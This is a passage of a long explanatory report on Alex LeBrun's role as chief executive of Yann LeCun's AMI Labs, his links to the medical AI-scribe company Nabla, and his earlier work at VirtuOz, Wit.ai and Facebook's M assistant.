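# Alex LeBrun as chief executive of AMI Labs, and his ties to Nabla

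## Who LeBrun and LeCun are, what their companies do, and what was announced when

Alex LeBrun is the chief executive of AMI Labs, an artificial intelligence company in Paris that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, the owner of Facebook. LeCun is its executive chairman, and the two men had already worked together at Facebook. LeBrun came to AMI from Nabla, a company he co-founded that makes note-taking software for doctors. He is also Nabla's executive chairman and directs its work on AI. Nabla is AMI's first announced partner. Clinicians use Nabla's product every day, while AMI is still doing research that it hopes will lead to products.

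### The two men and the two companies

Alexandre (Alex) LeBrun holds degrees from two French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, according to a biography by the investor Aleph. Before Nabla, he built and sold two companies. The software firm Nuance bought VirtuOz, which made chatbots for businesses, and Facebook bought Wit.ai, which made tools for interpreting ordinary language. He then led engineering for four years at FAIR, the Facebook research laboratory that LeCun had founded.

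LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which nearly all current AI rests. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as the founding director of FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). He remains a professor at New York University, according to a late November 2026 article in Le Monde Informatique, *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA*. His connection with Nabla predates AMI. He was one of Nabla's founding investors, and a company press release of February 2025, *Nabla Expands AI Offering with Dictation to Further Streamline Clinical Workflows*, lists him among its technical advisers while he was still at Meta.

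LeCun founded AMI because he disagreed with most of the industry about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI system trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce answers by making one such prediction after another. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," LeCun said on a podcast in 2025, as quoted by Smith. Scaling here means making the models larger and training them on more data. According to French Tech Journal's running list of AMI news, LeCun later said he had been talking about a "pure LLM", so it is somewhat unclear how far his criticism applies to today's products, many of which combine a language model with search and other tools.

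LeCun set up AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. It is unrelated to American Megatrends, the computer firmware maker also known as AMI. The company is headquartered in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Its website names seven founders, including LeBrun and LeCun. Some accounts therefore describe LeBrun as a co-founder, while others describe him as an executive LeCun hired, and both are fair. The site also says the company wants to apply its research to industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

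AMI is trying to build a world model, an AI system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions, so that a machine can use it to plan. For example, if a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, the world model receives the present scene and one possible arm movement, and predicts the resulting scene. The robot's planning software repeats this for other movements and sequences of movements, rejects any that would break a safety rule, and carries out the sequence whose predicted result is closest to having the cup on the shelf.

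The hard part is deciding what to predict. A camera image contains many details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact play of light on the cup, and a system that tries to forecast every pixel uses much of its computation on them. LeCun's design for world models, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), instead turns the scene into an abstract summary and predicts only the next summary. French Tech Journal's *Org chart*, an unofficial guide to the company's staff, describes JEPA as the foundation of AMI's approach. AMI argues that generative systems, which forecast the data itself, work poorly on most input from cameras and other sensors. It faces competition from Google DeepMind and Meta, which have worked on world models for years.

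Nabla is the older company and the more conventional business. LeBrun founded it with Delphine Groll, its chief operating officer, and Martin Raison, its chief technology officer, and it operates from Paris and New York. Its main product is an ambient AI assistant, or AI scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Nabla (2026) reported in July 2026 that more than 190 healthcare organisations and 100,000 clinicians were using it. Healthcare Dive's *Nabla names new CEO as AI scribe looks to scale* (2026) lists Microsoft and Amazon among its competitors, along with Epic and Oracle Health, which sell the electronic record systems that hospitals already use.

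Nabla's assistant relies on LLMs, which can hallucinate, meaning that they present as fact something that their input or the evidence does not support. In a clinical note, a hallucination might be a symptom that the patient never mentioned, which a doctor who reads the draft can strike out. The risk is greater with an agentic system, which carries out actions, such as placing an order, as well as producing text, because a mistake may take effect before anyone has read it. When Nabla (2025) announced its partnership with AMI, it listed hallucinations first among the constraints that make it hard to let LLMs make medical decisions on their own. Nabla wants to move from writing notes to carrying out tasks, and AMI is working on a kind of AI that it hopes will be reliable enough for that.

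LeBrun is chief executive of AMI, where LeCun is executive chairman. At Nabla, LeBrun is executive chairman and Brian Manning, a former health technology executive, is chief executive. A chief executive runs a company from day to day and answers to its board of directors. At many companies the chair does little more than lead the board, which appoints and oversees the chief executive, but an executive chairman also has a working role in the company alongside the chief executive. LeBrun therefore answers to the board at AMI and leads the board at Nabla. How much an executive chairman decides depends on the company and the people.

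### The order of events

The Chinese technology site DoNews reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company, according to the dated headlines on its page about him, *杨立昆* (LeCun's name in Chinese). LeCun confirmed this on 18 November, according to Smith, though some accounts give the 19th. He wrote that he was creating a startup to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research programme he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere. The company is named after that programme, and its official founding date is 15 December 2025.

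LeBrun's appointment became public three days later, on Thursday 18 December, when Nabla announced it in a press release and LeCun confirmed it in a brief LinkedIn post. *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation* (Bort, 2025) reported both the next day. The release first described the partnership, under which Nabla would get early use of AMI's technology, and then the change of job. LeBrun would step down as Nabla's chief executive to become chief executive of AMI, and would stay at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist. Groll would continue to run daily operations while the board looked for a permanent successor. Smith reported the news on 19 December and DoNews on 21 December, both together with AMI's plan to raise €500 million.

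In January 2026 LeCun talked in interviews about his break with Meta and why he preferred to let someone else be chief executive. By 5 January DoNews had summarised his complaints, including that Meta's AI strategy had grown too cautious and that its new AI leadership lacked research experience. AMI opened its website later that month. In *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup* (2026), published on or shortly before 24 January, TechCrunch treated the site as the company's first official confirmation that it was building world models. Nabla had already named the technology in its December press release.

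AMI announced its first funding on 10 March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the amount at $1.03 billion. Some of the coverage that week also presented LeBrun's appointment as new. Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-famous ex-employee Yann LeCun gets Alex LeBrun as CEO* describes the company as appointing a new chief executive while raising the money, and one of the March items in French Tech Journal's list also mentions both the billion dollars and a "new CEO".

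That date is wrong by almost three months. The December reports had already named LeBrun as chief executive, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (2026) stated on 26 February that he held the post and LeCun did not. LeBrun probably caused the mistake unintentionally. Telecom Live also reports him saying that he was joining LeCun and the founding team, so he seems to have made his own announcement at the launch, and a reporter who had missed the December news could easily have mistaken it for the appointment.

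The March reports may be more accurate about when LeBrun started work. Nabla's December release described the move in the future tense, and Healthcare Dive wrote in July 2026 that he had taken the AMI job "earlier this year". Neither company appears to have given an exact start date. It is safest to say that LeCun and Nabla named LeBrun in December 2025 and that he took over in the first months of 2026.

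LeCun chose his chief executive before AMI closed its funding round, so the investors of March 2026 already knew who would run the company. The correct date matters because, if the two events had happened together, one might suspect that the investors had made hiring an experienced manager a condition of investing. They could still have had some say in private, since talks with investors were under way by mid-December, but nothing in the public sequence of events suggests it.

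Nabla had no permanent chief executive for seven months, until it appointed Manning on 21 July 2026. Manning had been president and chief revenue officer of Bamboo Health, whose software helps coordinate patients' care. An item in French Tech Journal's list, based on a French press report, has LeBrun stepping down as head of Nabla at that point, but Nabla had announced his move the previous December, and he kept a senior role there afterwards. In the July release, Nabla wrote that he would continue to lead its long-term AI strategy, model development and product vision. In an interview that Nabla (2026) published on its blog the next day, Manning described LeBrun as shaping that strategy while also leading AMI alongside LeCun. Nabla's release also put AMI's fundraising at more than $1.2 billion, well above the March figure, and did not explain the difference.

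LeBrun's title at Nabla has changed slightly since December 2025, when he was to be chairman and chief AI scientist. By July 2026 the company was calling him executive chairman and chief AI officer. As of 29 October 2026, the leadership list in Nabla's *Bringing clinicians back to patients* has him as co-founder, executive chairman and chief AI scientist. The addition of "executive" may be significant, because it implies regular work inside the company, or it may only describe more exactly what he was already doing, since Nabla had put him in charge of its long-term technical strategy from the start.

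In early December 2026, LeBrun was still chief executive of AMI Labs and held both posts at Nabla, and neither company had announced a change.

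## How LeCun and LeBrun divide the running of AMI Labs

LeBrun runs AMI day to day, and LeCun sets its scientific direction. Built In reported in February 2026 that this division was intentional and left LeCun free to focus on long-term research.

LeCun also teaches and supervises graduate students at New York University. French Tech Journal lists LeBrun in Paris and LeCun in both Paris and New York, so the two presumably spend much of the year apart.

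LeCun's university work and his AMI work overlap. In October 2026, he and four other AMI researchers released H-JEPA, a version of his design that stacks several world models in levels. The top level predicts furthest ahead and passes a subgoal to the level below, which plans over a shorter period. According to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, using three levels raised the success rate on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, from 18% to 73%. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is LeCun's doctoral student at the university and became an intern at AMI in May. LeCun therefore still takes part in research, though readers can't tell from his name on the paper how much of the work he did.

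### LeCun's reasons, and the precedent at FAIR

LeCun picked LeBrun as chief executive himself, Smith reported in Fortune (2025). In January 2026, LeCun told the Financial Times that he had not taken the job because he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old". He saw his own task as inspiring people, according to The Decoder. In the Financial Times interview and another with MIT Technology Review, he also called himself a scientist who "can't be a CEO" and said he had disliked being a director at FAIR.

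LeCun's modest account of handing the chief executive job to LeBrun is more believable than most such accounts from founders, because he had given up a management job before.

In January 2018 Quartz reported that LeCun was stepping down as head of FAIR at Facebook to become the company's chief AI scientist, and that Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, would succeed him. Pesenti also took over the Applied Machine Learning group, which put AI into products such as the News Feed, and reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer.

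It is not quite right to say that Pesenti succeeded LeCun. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*, Pesenti took a new post as vice-president of AI and did not replace LeCun as director of FAIR, where the management had changed several months before. This fits a Facebook spokesman's statement, reported by the South China Morning Post, that several of FAIR's leaders would report to Pesenti, which put his post a level above theirs. It also fits LeCun's biography at Dartmouth, which lists him as director until 2017. It seems that LeCun gave up managing FAIR in 2017, and that Facebook then put Pesenti in charge of both research and its application.

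As chief AI scientist at Facebook, LeCun kept scientific direction, AI strategy and what Analytics India Magazine reported as external "evangelism", or promoting the work in public. His role at AMI is very similar. LeBrun spent four years at FAIR after Facebook bought his company in 2015, so he was probably there for at least part of LeCun's change of role.

One large difference from Facebook is that no executive at AMI ranks above LeCun. At Facebook, Schroepfer and ultimately Mark Zuckerberg could overrule both LeCun and Pesenti. LeCun came to find it "politically difficult" to stay, and The Decoder took its headline from his remark, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do". At AMI he has again left the management to someone else, but this time he chose the person and chairs the board that person answers to.

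### The other officers

Four more co-founders hold senior posts. French Tech Journal gives these details:

| Officer | Post at AMI | Location | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer | Paris | Twelve years at Meta, where he was vice-president for Europe; earlier ran the advertising arm of the broadcaster TF1 and was chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer | New York | Google DeepMind and FAIR; assistant professor at New York University |
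| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer | Paris | Senior director at FAIR; professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Michael Rabbat | Vice-president of world models | Montreal | Director of FAIR's Montreal laboratory; professor at McGill University |

Solly knows how to run a large organisation in several countries and how to deal with the French state, which leaves LeBrun more time for strategy, investors and partners.

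The three scientific posts are harder to tell apart because all of AMI's science and research is aimed at world models. Location may explain part of the division. French Tech Journal's chart places most of the New York researchers with Xie, several Paris researchers with Fung and a Montreal engineer with Rabbat, while Min Lin heads the Singapore office. But the publication says it inferred the reporting lines from public announcements and LinkedIn. Xie, Fung and Rabbat may report to LeBrun, as officers normally do to a chief executive, and still take scientific direction from LeCun.

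All four worked at Meta, as did LeCun and LeBrun, which should make it easier for them to work together. It also means LeBrun manages several scientists who came from the laboratory LeCun founded.

### Who probably decides what

The titles leave a lot open, so most of this is inference.

LeBrun probably has the main say over budgets, contracts, offices and hiring outside research. At the launch, LeCun told Tech Europe (*The entire industry is digging the same trench*) that AMI planned to share selected research advances with large companies in robotics, wearable devices and manufacturing. Choosing those companies and negotiating what they pay and what they may do with the technology is ordinary work for a chief executive, and LeBrun has experience of it. French Tech Journal lists Léopold Treppoz as LeBrun's chief of staff and Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet as another chief of staff, who works on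 partnerships with industrial companies.

LeCun and the other scientists probably decide which designs to test, what counts as a good result and which researchers to recruit. Some of this is hardly open to debate, because LeCun founded AMI as an alternative to LLMs and turning it into another chatbot company would defeat its purpose.

The difficult decisions are partly scientific and partly commercial. For example, a robot maker might offer to pay for planning software that works on its mechanical arm within six months, while the researchers want the same computers to train a more general model. The scientists would know best how long the general model might take, and LeBrun would know best whether the company could afford to wait, but neither would settle which project to choose. According to The French Tech Journal, Fung has said that the commercial side matters, but that AMI exists to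 advance the scientific study of intelligence and make machines that benefit people. If her colleagues agree, they will expect some of these decisions to favor research. AMI has raised more than $1 billion, so it can put off many of them for a while.

The two men's roles also overlap in practice. LeCun explained the hiring and partnership plans to Tech Europe, and he has his own support staff. Sean Nguyen, who assisted him at Meta, is AMI's director of operations in New York and describes himself as part of the "Office of Yann LeCun".

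### Shares, votes and the board

If LeCun and LeBrun disagreed and neither gave way, the outcome would depend on the company's legal structure, only part of which is easy to find. AMI's legal entity is a French simplified joint-stock company (SAS), originally named PengyouCo, which started with €10,000 of share capital. French law requires an SAS to have a president, who represents it in dealings with others, and leaves most other arrangements to its articles of association, including whether it has a board. AMI calls LeCun its chairman, so it presumably has a board. *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), AMI's launch announcement on the website of its investor Cathay Capital, names the officers and main investors, but not the directors or anyone's stake.

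The titles people use at work may also differ from their legal ones. The French Tech Journal reported that an early AMI employee named Giraut-Pierron, now vice-president of finance, was "officially a director general". That title often means chief executive in everyday French, but in an SAS it can mean an officer with power to represent the company.

The French Tech Journal reported that in December 2025 AMI updated its articles to divide one million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten times the voting rights. The publication's summary does not identify the holders of the preference shares.

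Each preference share carries ten votes, so a person who held all of them and no other shares would need slightly more than 9% of the company to outvote everyone else. For example, 90,910 preference shares would carry 909,100 votes, while the other 909,090 shares would carry one vote each. LeCun could win any ordinary shareholder vote if he held such a block, but he would need allies if the founders split the preference shares evenly.

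These terms predate the funding round, and AMI may have changed them since. However, the investors do not appear to have taken control. They valued the company at $3.5 billion before investing $1.03 billion, which implies that they bought about 23% of it. The French Tech Journal's *AMI*, an account of the company's filings, reports that at least 67 investors received standard protections while the founders kept strong control. Such protections usually let investors block a few major steps, such as a sale of the company, but leave others to run it.

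In a company with this many founders, "founder control" could still mean, for example, that LeCun can decide alone, or that the founders can outvote the investors only if they vote together. LeBrun's position would be much weaker if LeCun can decide alone.

### Arguments for and against the arrangement

The argument for this division is that LeBrun has founded three companies and sold two of them, while LeCun says he is bad at management and still produces research. Serving as chief executive would take up much of the time LeCun now gives to science, and many of AMI's researchers joined to work on it with him.

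LeBrun also seems to have helped raise the money. Denis Barrier heads Cathay Innovation, one of the five firms that led the funding round. He said his firm had backed LeBrun at Nabla from the early days and that its first discussion of AMI was "a conversation between partners" who already trusted each other. Investors tend to praise companies they have just bought into, which makes his account weaker evidence. But Barrier had watched LeBrun work for years, and he cited LeBrun's record before LeCun's scientific vision when explaining the investment.

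The main argument against this division of roles is that it is unclear who has the final say. LeBrun used to work under LeCun and owes him the job. If they disagree, LeBrun may give way before anyone calls a vote, and staff who dislike one of his decisions may take it to LeCun. But LeBrun has some bargaining power too. If he left, LeCun would have to find another chief executive quickly or do the job himself, which he says he cannot do. LeCun also dislikes management, so he is unlikely to interfere in routine matters. The risk seems greatest in decisions that involve both science and business, where each man could reasonably expect to have the final say.

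LeCun's fame complicates this division. Bort reported that he called AMI "my new startup" when he confirmed LeBrun's appointment, and in March Bloomberg opened its story on the funding by saying that LeCun had raised the money. His fame is a great advantage in recruiting and fundraising, but it also means that the public hears about AMI mostly from LeCun, who does not run it.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview in which LeCun called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded" and discussed his own plans for AMI. LeBrun is more careful, and avoids terms such as "superintelligence" when he describes AMI's systems, according to The French Tech Journal. A chief executive can normally ask a colleague to tone down remarks that might put off a customer, but it is harder to ask the chairman, particularly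 when his outspokenness is part of the company's appeal.

LeCun also has a lot of other work. On 10 July 2026, a new venture capital firm, Extelligence Invest, named him as a partner. He withdrew the same day, and the firm collapsed within about eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s new VC fund lasted eight hours. Then it vanished*. Sifted's *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund — then quit. What happened?* (2026) said that week that he still had "a lot on his plate".

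Less than a month later LeCun joined another fund, 224 Ventures. It has more than $100 million in assets and invests $1 million to $5 million in each young AI company it backs, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*. Everything Startups' *224 Ventures* lists Shaun Johnson as founder and managing partner and LeCun as a "Frontier AI Partner", a title he shares with the researcher Oriol Vinyals. An item in The French Tech Journal's list says LeCun runs the firm, but this looks like a mistake. His role may therefore be limited to advice and introductions, which need not take much time. There could also be a conflict of interest if the fund backs a company that competes with AMI for customers or staff.

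LeCun has also joined the scientific advisory board of Cellular Intelligence, which applies AI to medicine, and he lectures widely. None of these commitments would be unusual for a senior scientist, and his post at AMI leaves him more time for them than LeBrun's would. But LeBrun also has commitments outside AMI, at Nabla.

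## LeBrun's work before Nabla: VirtuOz, Wit.ai and Facebook

Before Nabla, LeBrun spent about sixteen years working on software to infer what people want from what they type or say. His degrees from École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris may well come from one continuous course, because many Polytechnique students finish their studies at a specialised school, and Télécom Paris is one for computing and telecommunications. Aleph's *Alexandre Lebrun* mentions no doctorate, and he has worked as a founder and engineering manager rather than as a research scientist.

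### VirtuOz

LeBrun founded VirtuOz in Paris in 2002 with Callixte Cauchois and Laurent Landowski. He believed that people would eventually have a personal virtual assistant to help run their work and private lives, according to a January 2012 profile, Xconomy's *VirtuOz Says Virtual Agents are “Siri for the Enterprise”*. VirtuOz started with a more limited product, a virtual agent that answered customers' questions on a single company's website, and launched it in 2004. By 2008 its clients included eBay and the French rail booking site Voyages-Sncf, and it later added PayPal, AT&T and Symantec. Most of the agents had a name and a face, such as PayPal's Sarah.

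*VirtuOz Intelligent Virtual Agent* (2012), a product evaluation, explains that people wrote a VirtuOz agent's answers in advance and the software had to find the right one. If a visitor to an auction site typed "I want to cancel my bid", the software first analysed the sentence to work out its meaning. RISC's *VirtuOz conversational agents* (2008), a summary of a company talk, traces the analyser to meaning-text theory, a branch of linguistics that describes how one meaning can take many wordings. "Please withdraw my offer" could therefore lead to the same answer.

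The software then compared the visitor's question with its prepared answers and chose the best match. If the right answer depended on something the visitor had not mentioned, such as which auction they meant, the agent followed a script, asking a prepared question and using the reply to choose the next step. If a client had connected the agent to its own systems, the agent could also carry out simple tasks, such as updating a customer's record.

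VirtuOz hoped to make these dialogues improve by themselves. The 2008 summary lists a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a sequence of actions, as a next step. Each point in a conversation would be a state, and each question the agent might ask would be an action. The software would receive a reward when a conversation ended well and gradually learn which questions led to that outcome. It is unclear whether VirtuOz ever used this method in its product.

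An agent could only deal with subjects that people had prepared for it. Xconomy found that VirtuOz's own agent, Chloe, could explain the company's history and prices but not how its software differed from its competitors'. It sent visitors with harder questions to a form or a phone number. The agents were still useful because customers tend to ask the same questions. Steve Adams, then the chief executive, said they cost a tenth as much as any service with human staff. The company reported 144 million conversations in 2010.

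LeBrun did not run VirtuOz throughout, as Adams's title shows. *VirtuOz raises 11.4m from MDV in Series B funding* names LeBrun as chief executive when the company announced the $11.4 million investment. Xconomy reports that in 2009 VirtuOz raised that round, moved its headquarters to the San Francisco Bay Area and appointed Adams, who had led another company backed by the main investor. By the second half of 2012 LeBrun was chief executive again. He had therefore worked as a founder alongside a chief executive from outside, as he now does at Nabla, long before he took the job at AMI.

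The reason for his return is not public, but VirtuOz may have been struggling. In January 2012 it had 70 employees, and Adams aimed to double its number of clients that year. By July it had about 50 employees and claimed about 25 customers. The speech technology company Nuance bought it soon afterwards.

Evidence from the time indicates that Nuance bought VirtuOz in January 2013, though Aleph and French Tech Journal's *Alexandre LeBrun* both date the purchase to 2012. *VirtuOz Has Been Acquired by Nuance* (2013), a notice from the financial adviser Kroll, is dated 10 January 2013. Two months later, Opus Research's *Nuance quick to launch a multi channel PVA combining Nina and VirtuOz* (2013) also placed the deal in January. The companies may have agreed terms at the end of 2012, which would explain the earlier date.

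Nuance already had a virtual assistant called Nina, which had begun on smartphones. VirtuOz gave it a version for websites, soon renamed Nina Web. According to Opus Research, about 75% of VirtuOz's customers already bought from Nuance, so if VirtuOz still had about 25 customers, only about six were new to Nuance.

Nuance renamed VirtuOz's product and replaced its language technology within about a year of buying the company. According to Seybold (2014), in *Nina Web from Nuance*, Nuance's developers had almost finished this "brain transplant", as they called it, by January 2014. They were replacing VirtuOz's technology for analysing and matching questions with Nuance's own, which used neural networks trained on example questions. The answers still came from a prepared list.

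### Did LeBrun help build Siri?

There is no good evidence for the claim, made in some AI-generated summaries of LeBrun's career, that he helped build the technology behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The dates also count against it. Siri came out of SRI International, a research institute in California, and was on the iPhone by February 2010 (Opus Research, *Siri debuts on iPhone*, 2010), almost three years before Nuance bought VirtuOz.

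The mistake probably comes from Adams's sales pitch that VirtuOz was basically Siri for enterprises, a comparison journalists repeated for years. Snyder (2015), in *Is Facebook channeling the power of Siri*, extended the comparison to LeBrun's next company, Wit.ai.

LeBrun also has an indirect connection to Siri through Nuance. Siri co-creator Tom Gruber writes in *Intelligent UI* that the team did not develop Siri's speech recognition, and most accounts name Nuance as the supplier. But VirtuOz's technology matched typed questions to answers rather than turning speech into words. LeBrun had also started Wit.ai by mid-2013, so he cannot have spent long at Nuance.

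### Wit.ai

VirtuOz sold companies a finished agent, whereas LeBrun's next company, Wit.ai, offered only the part that interprets language and let other programmers build on it. He called this a "Twilio or Stripe model" (Ohanian, 2014, *Wit.ai (YC W14) is Twilio for natural language*). Twilio and Stripe let programmers add phone calls or payments to an app with a few lines of code, and Wit.ai let them add spoken and written commands in the same way. His co-founders were Willy Blandin and, according to Rauline (2015) in *Les Echos*, Landowski again.

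A developer building a voice-controlled alarm clock, for example, would type in sentences such as "Wake me up at seven" and "Set an alarm for 5:30 tomorrow". For each one, the developer would mark the intent, which is what the user wants done (here, to set an alarm), and the entities, which are the details needed to do it (here, mainly the time). Wit.ai used these examples to train a statistical model that could also handle other sentences.

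A user might then say "Set the alarm for 6am". Wit.ai first converted the speech to text. A classifier then used the words to estimate the probability of each possible intent, with "set" and "alarm" both raising the probability that the user wanted to set an alarm. Another part of the system labelled "6am" as a time. Wit.ai apparently used maximum entropy classifiers and conditional random fields for these two tasks. Both were well-established statistical methods, simpler than the deep learning LeCun's laboratory worked on.

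Chatbot Tech's *A Review of Facebook's Wit.ai* shows the software's result for a request to set a 6am alarm. Wit.ai returned the intent "alarm_set" with a confidence of 0.953, the setting "on", and a time from 6:00 to 7:00 on 14 February 2018. The user had not mentioned a date, so the software supplied one, and it treated "6am" as the whole hour. The developer had to write the code that took the start of that hour and set the alarm. The developer could also have the app ask the user to repeat any request that came back with low confidence.

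LeBrun kept Wit.ai free and open because he wanted it to process as many requests as possible, according to Opus Research's *Facebook buys an open platform for voice based intelligent assistance* (2015). He knew from experience that such software gets much better as it handles more requests. By January 2015, Wit.ai had attracted more than 6,000 developers, who had built hundreds of apps.

Facebook bought Wit.ai on 5 January 2015 for an undisclosed sum. The company was eighteen months old and had raised $3 million three months earlier. Opus Research saw the purchase as partly a way to hire LeBrun and Blandin. Constine (2015) suggested in *Facebook acquiert Wit.ai, startup financée par Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Alven Capital* that the technology could also help Facebook add voice input to Messenger and attract developers who might later buy advertising.

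Wit.ai outlasted VirtuOz. API Evangelist's undated *Wit.AI* describes the service as a free platform from Meta, so it dates from after Facebook changed its name in 2021. Developers were still training Wit.ai with example sentences then.

LeCun doubted this general approach. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Teaching machines to understand us*, that assistants like Siri, which sorted what people said into a small number of categories, "don't really understand the text". His criticism also applies to LeBrun's first two companies. Wit.ai could recognise a request for an alarm without any information about what alarms are for.

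### Facebook M

In August 2015 Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, and gave a small group of users access to it. The core of the M team came from LeBrun's startup, Wit.ai, according to TechCentral. M could answer questions, buy things, have gifts delivered, and book restaurants and travel.

M could do all this because it had human help. Facebook's *Teaching machines to see and understand*, a post from November 2015, describes the process. When a user typed a request, the software suggested a response. A human operator, or "trainer", judged the suggestion and produced the reply, and the software learned from what the operator did. For example, M learned to ask first about the budget and delivery address when someone wanted to order flowers. Facebook credited FAIR's memory networks with speeding up this learning. These are neural networks with a kind of short-term memory,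 which lets them answer questions about a text they have just processed.

When the software could not handle a request, the operator took over. This allowed users to get M to draw pictures and send parrots to a news organisation, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*.

M was expensive to expand because it relied on human trainers. Facebook wanted to offer it to billions of people, and acknowledged in the November post that the software would first have to handle most requests without human help. In 2015 Facebook had "a few dozen" trainers, and David Marcus, who ran Messenger, expected to employ "thousands" over time, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. Even thousands would have been far too few, because Messenger had 1.2 billion users by 2017. If one trainer could look after 1,000 of them, Facebook would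 have needed 1.2 million.

The team insisted to TechCentral that the software already did the vast majority of the work. Even if that was true, it may not have saved much money, because a trainer still had to read the conversation before approving a good suggestion. Large savings would come only when nobody had to check. Nabla's software also drafts notes for human review, but the reviewer is the doctor, who would otherwise write the note and whom Nabla does not pay.

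By 2017 Landowski was the head of M, so LeBrun was not in charge for the whole project. Landowski was unsure when the software could take over from the trainers. He told MIT Technology Review that the team sometimes said three or five years, and added, "But maybe it's 10 years or more", as quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook’s perfect impossible chatbot*.

On 8 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would close M, its personal assistant, on 19 January. It gave no real reason in its statement, printed in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), saying only that it had learned what people wanted from an assistant and would use this in other projects. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) blamed M's reliance on human staff, which is very likely right, given what Facebook had written in 2015 about the need to do without them. One automated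 feature, which offered suggestions to Messenger users, continued after M closed, according to Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M*.

The November 2015 post also helps explain why LeBrun might find AMI attractive. Facebook wrote that M would need prediction and planning, as well as language and vision, to act without help. FAIR had only recently started working on prediction. One of its experimental systems looked at unsteady stacks of blocks and predicted whether they would fall, and it was right 90% of the time. AMI's world models are a far more ambitious attempt at this kind of prediction. So ten years before AMI, LeBrun had seen a product held back partly because it lacked abilities AMI is trying to build, though world models may not be the only way to provide them.

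### LeBrun at FAIR

Aleph describes LeBrun as head of engineering at Facebook's FAIR for four years, while French Tech Journal says he was director of engineering there from 2015 to 2018, and that Nabla started in 2018. He would have spent nearly four years at Facebook if he left late in 2018, and closer to three if he left early that year.

Both biographies give the wrong year for the Nuance purchase, and French Tech Journal also dates the end of his time as Nabla's chief executive to 2024, a year too early. Because neither is reliable for exact dates, "three to four years" is about as precise as one can be.

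The four years in Aleph's biography probably cover all of LeBrun's work at Facebook, including any work on M, so he may not have spent all of them at FAIR. M was a Messenger product, although Business Insider reported in 2015 that the AI behind it belonged to FAIR.

Whether his title was "head" or "director" is harder to settle, because there seems to be no announcement of his appointment from the time. The difference may not mean much, since a company can give someone the rank of director and the job of heading a department. Either way, he would have managed engineers, who in a research laboratory typically build the software and computing systems that scientists need for their experiments, and help other teams use the results. This was probably the closest LeBrun had come to his present job, in which he again organises work whose scientific direction LeCun sets.

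TechCrunch reported that LeBrun worked under LeCun's leadership at FAIR. LeCun stopped managing the laboratory in January 2018, when he became chief AI scientist, so he was LeBrun's director for three years at most, and for less if LeBrun spent his first months at Facebook outside FAIR. Their teams were connected by November 2015, when M was already using FAIR's memory networks. Little public evidence shows how often the two men dealt with each other in person, but LeCun evidently thought well of LeBrun, because he later invested in Nabla.

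## How Nabla grew under LeBrun, and what it learned about language models

LeBrun left Facebook in 2018 hoping to build something like M for a narrower field. In Nabla's *From Zuck's Office to Personalized Healthcare* (2022), he called M a "semi-failure" and blamed the difficulty of making one assistant good at so many things, especially with only a loose definition of success for it to learn from. His explanation fits with M's dependence on human trainers, because a wider range of requests includes more that only a person can handle.

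LeBrun kept the idea of software that helps skilled people do their work, and looked at several industries before settling on healthcare. Doctors and nurses told him they needed the help, but he knew that many health startups had failed because they could not sell their products. By his account, the team hesitated until LeCun, who also invested, came to the office and told them to go ahead.

LeBrun co-founded Nabla with Martin Raison and Delphine Groll. Raison had worked with him at Wit.ai and Facebook. Groll had run business development and communications at two media groups, Aufeminin and My Little Paris, according to *Nabla is building a healthcare super app for women*, a TechCrunch report from April 2021. Laurent Landowski, who had founded VirtuOz with LeBrun, became Nabla's chief product officer.

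### From an online clinic to an AI scribe

LeBrun admitted that the team knew little about healthcare at first. Nabla opened its own online clinic for women, in France and the UK, to learn how doctors and patients behaved. On 8 April 2021 it launched an app that let women send questions to a general practitioner, gynaecologist, midwife, nurse, nutritionist or physiotherapist. A few questions a month were free, and Nabla planned to charge for extra features later. The company had already raised €17 million ($20.2 million). LeBrun (2025) says in *$70M Series C* that it hired 50 doctors.

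Hundreds of patients signed up on the first day, but medical privacy prevented LeBrun and the other non-medical staff from seeing what patients had asked or finding out whether the answers had helped. To improve the software at Wit.ai, he had relied on a steady supply of users' requests, but in healthcare he had to depend much more on what clinicians told him.

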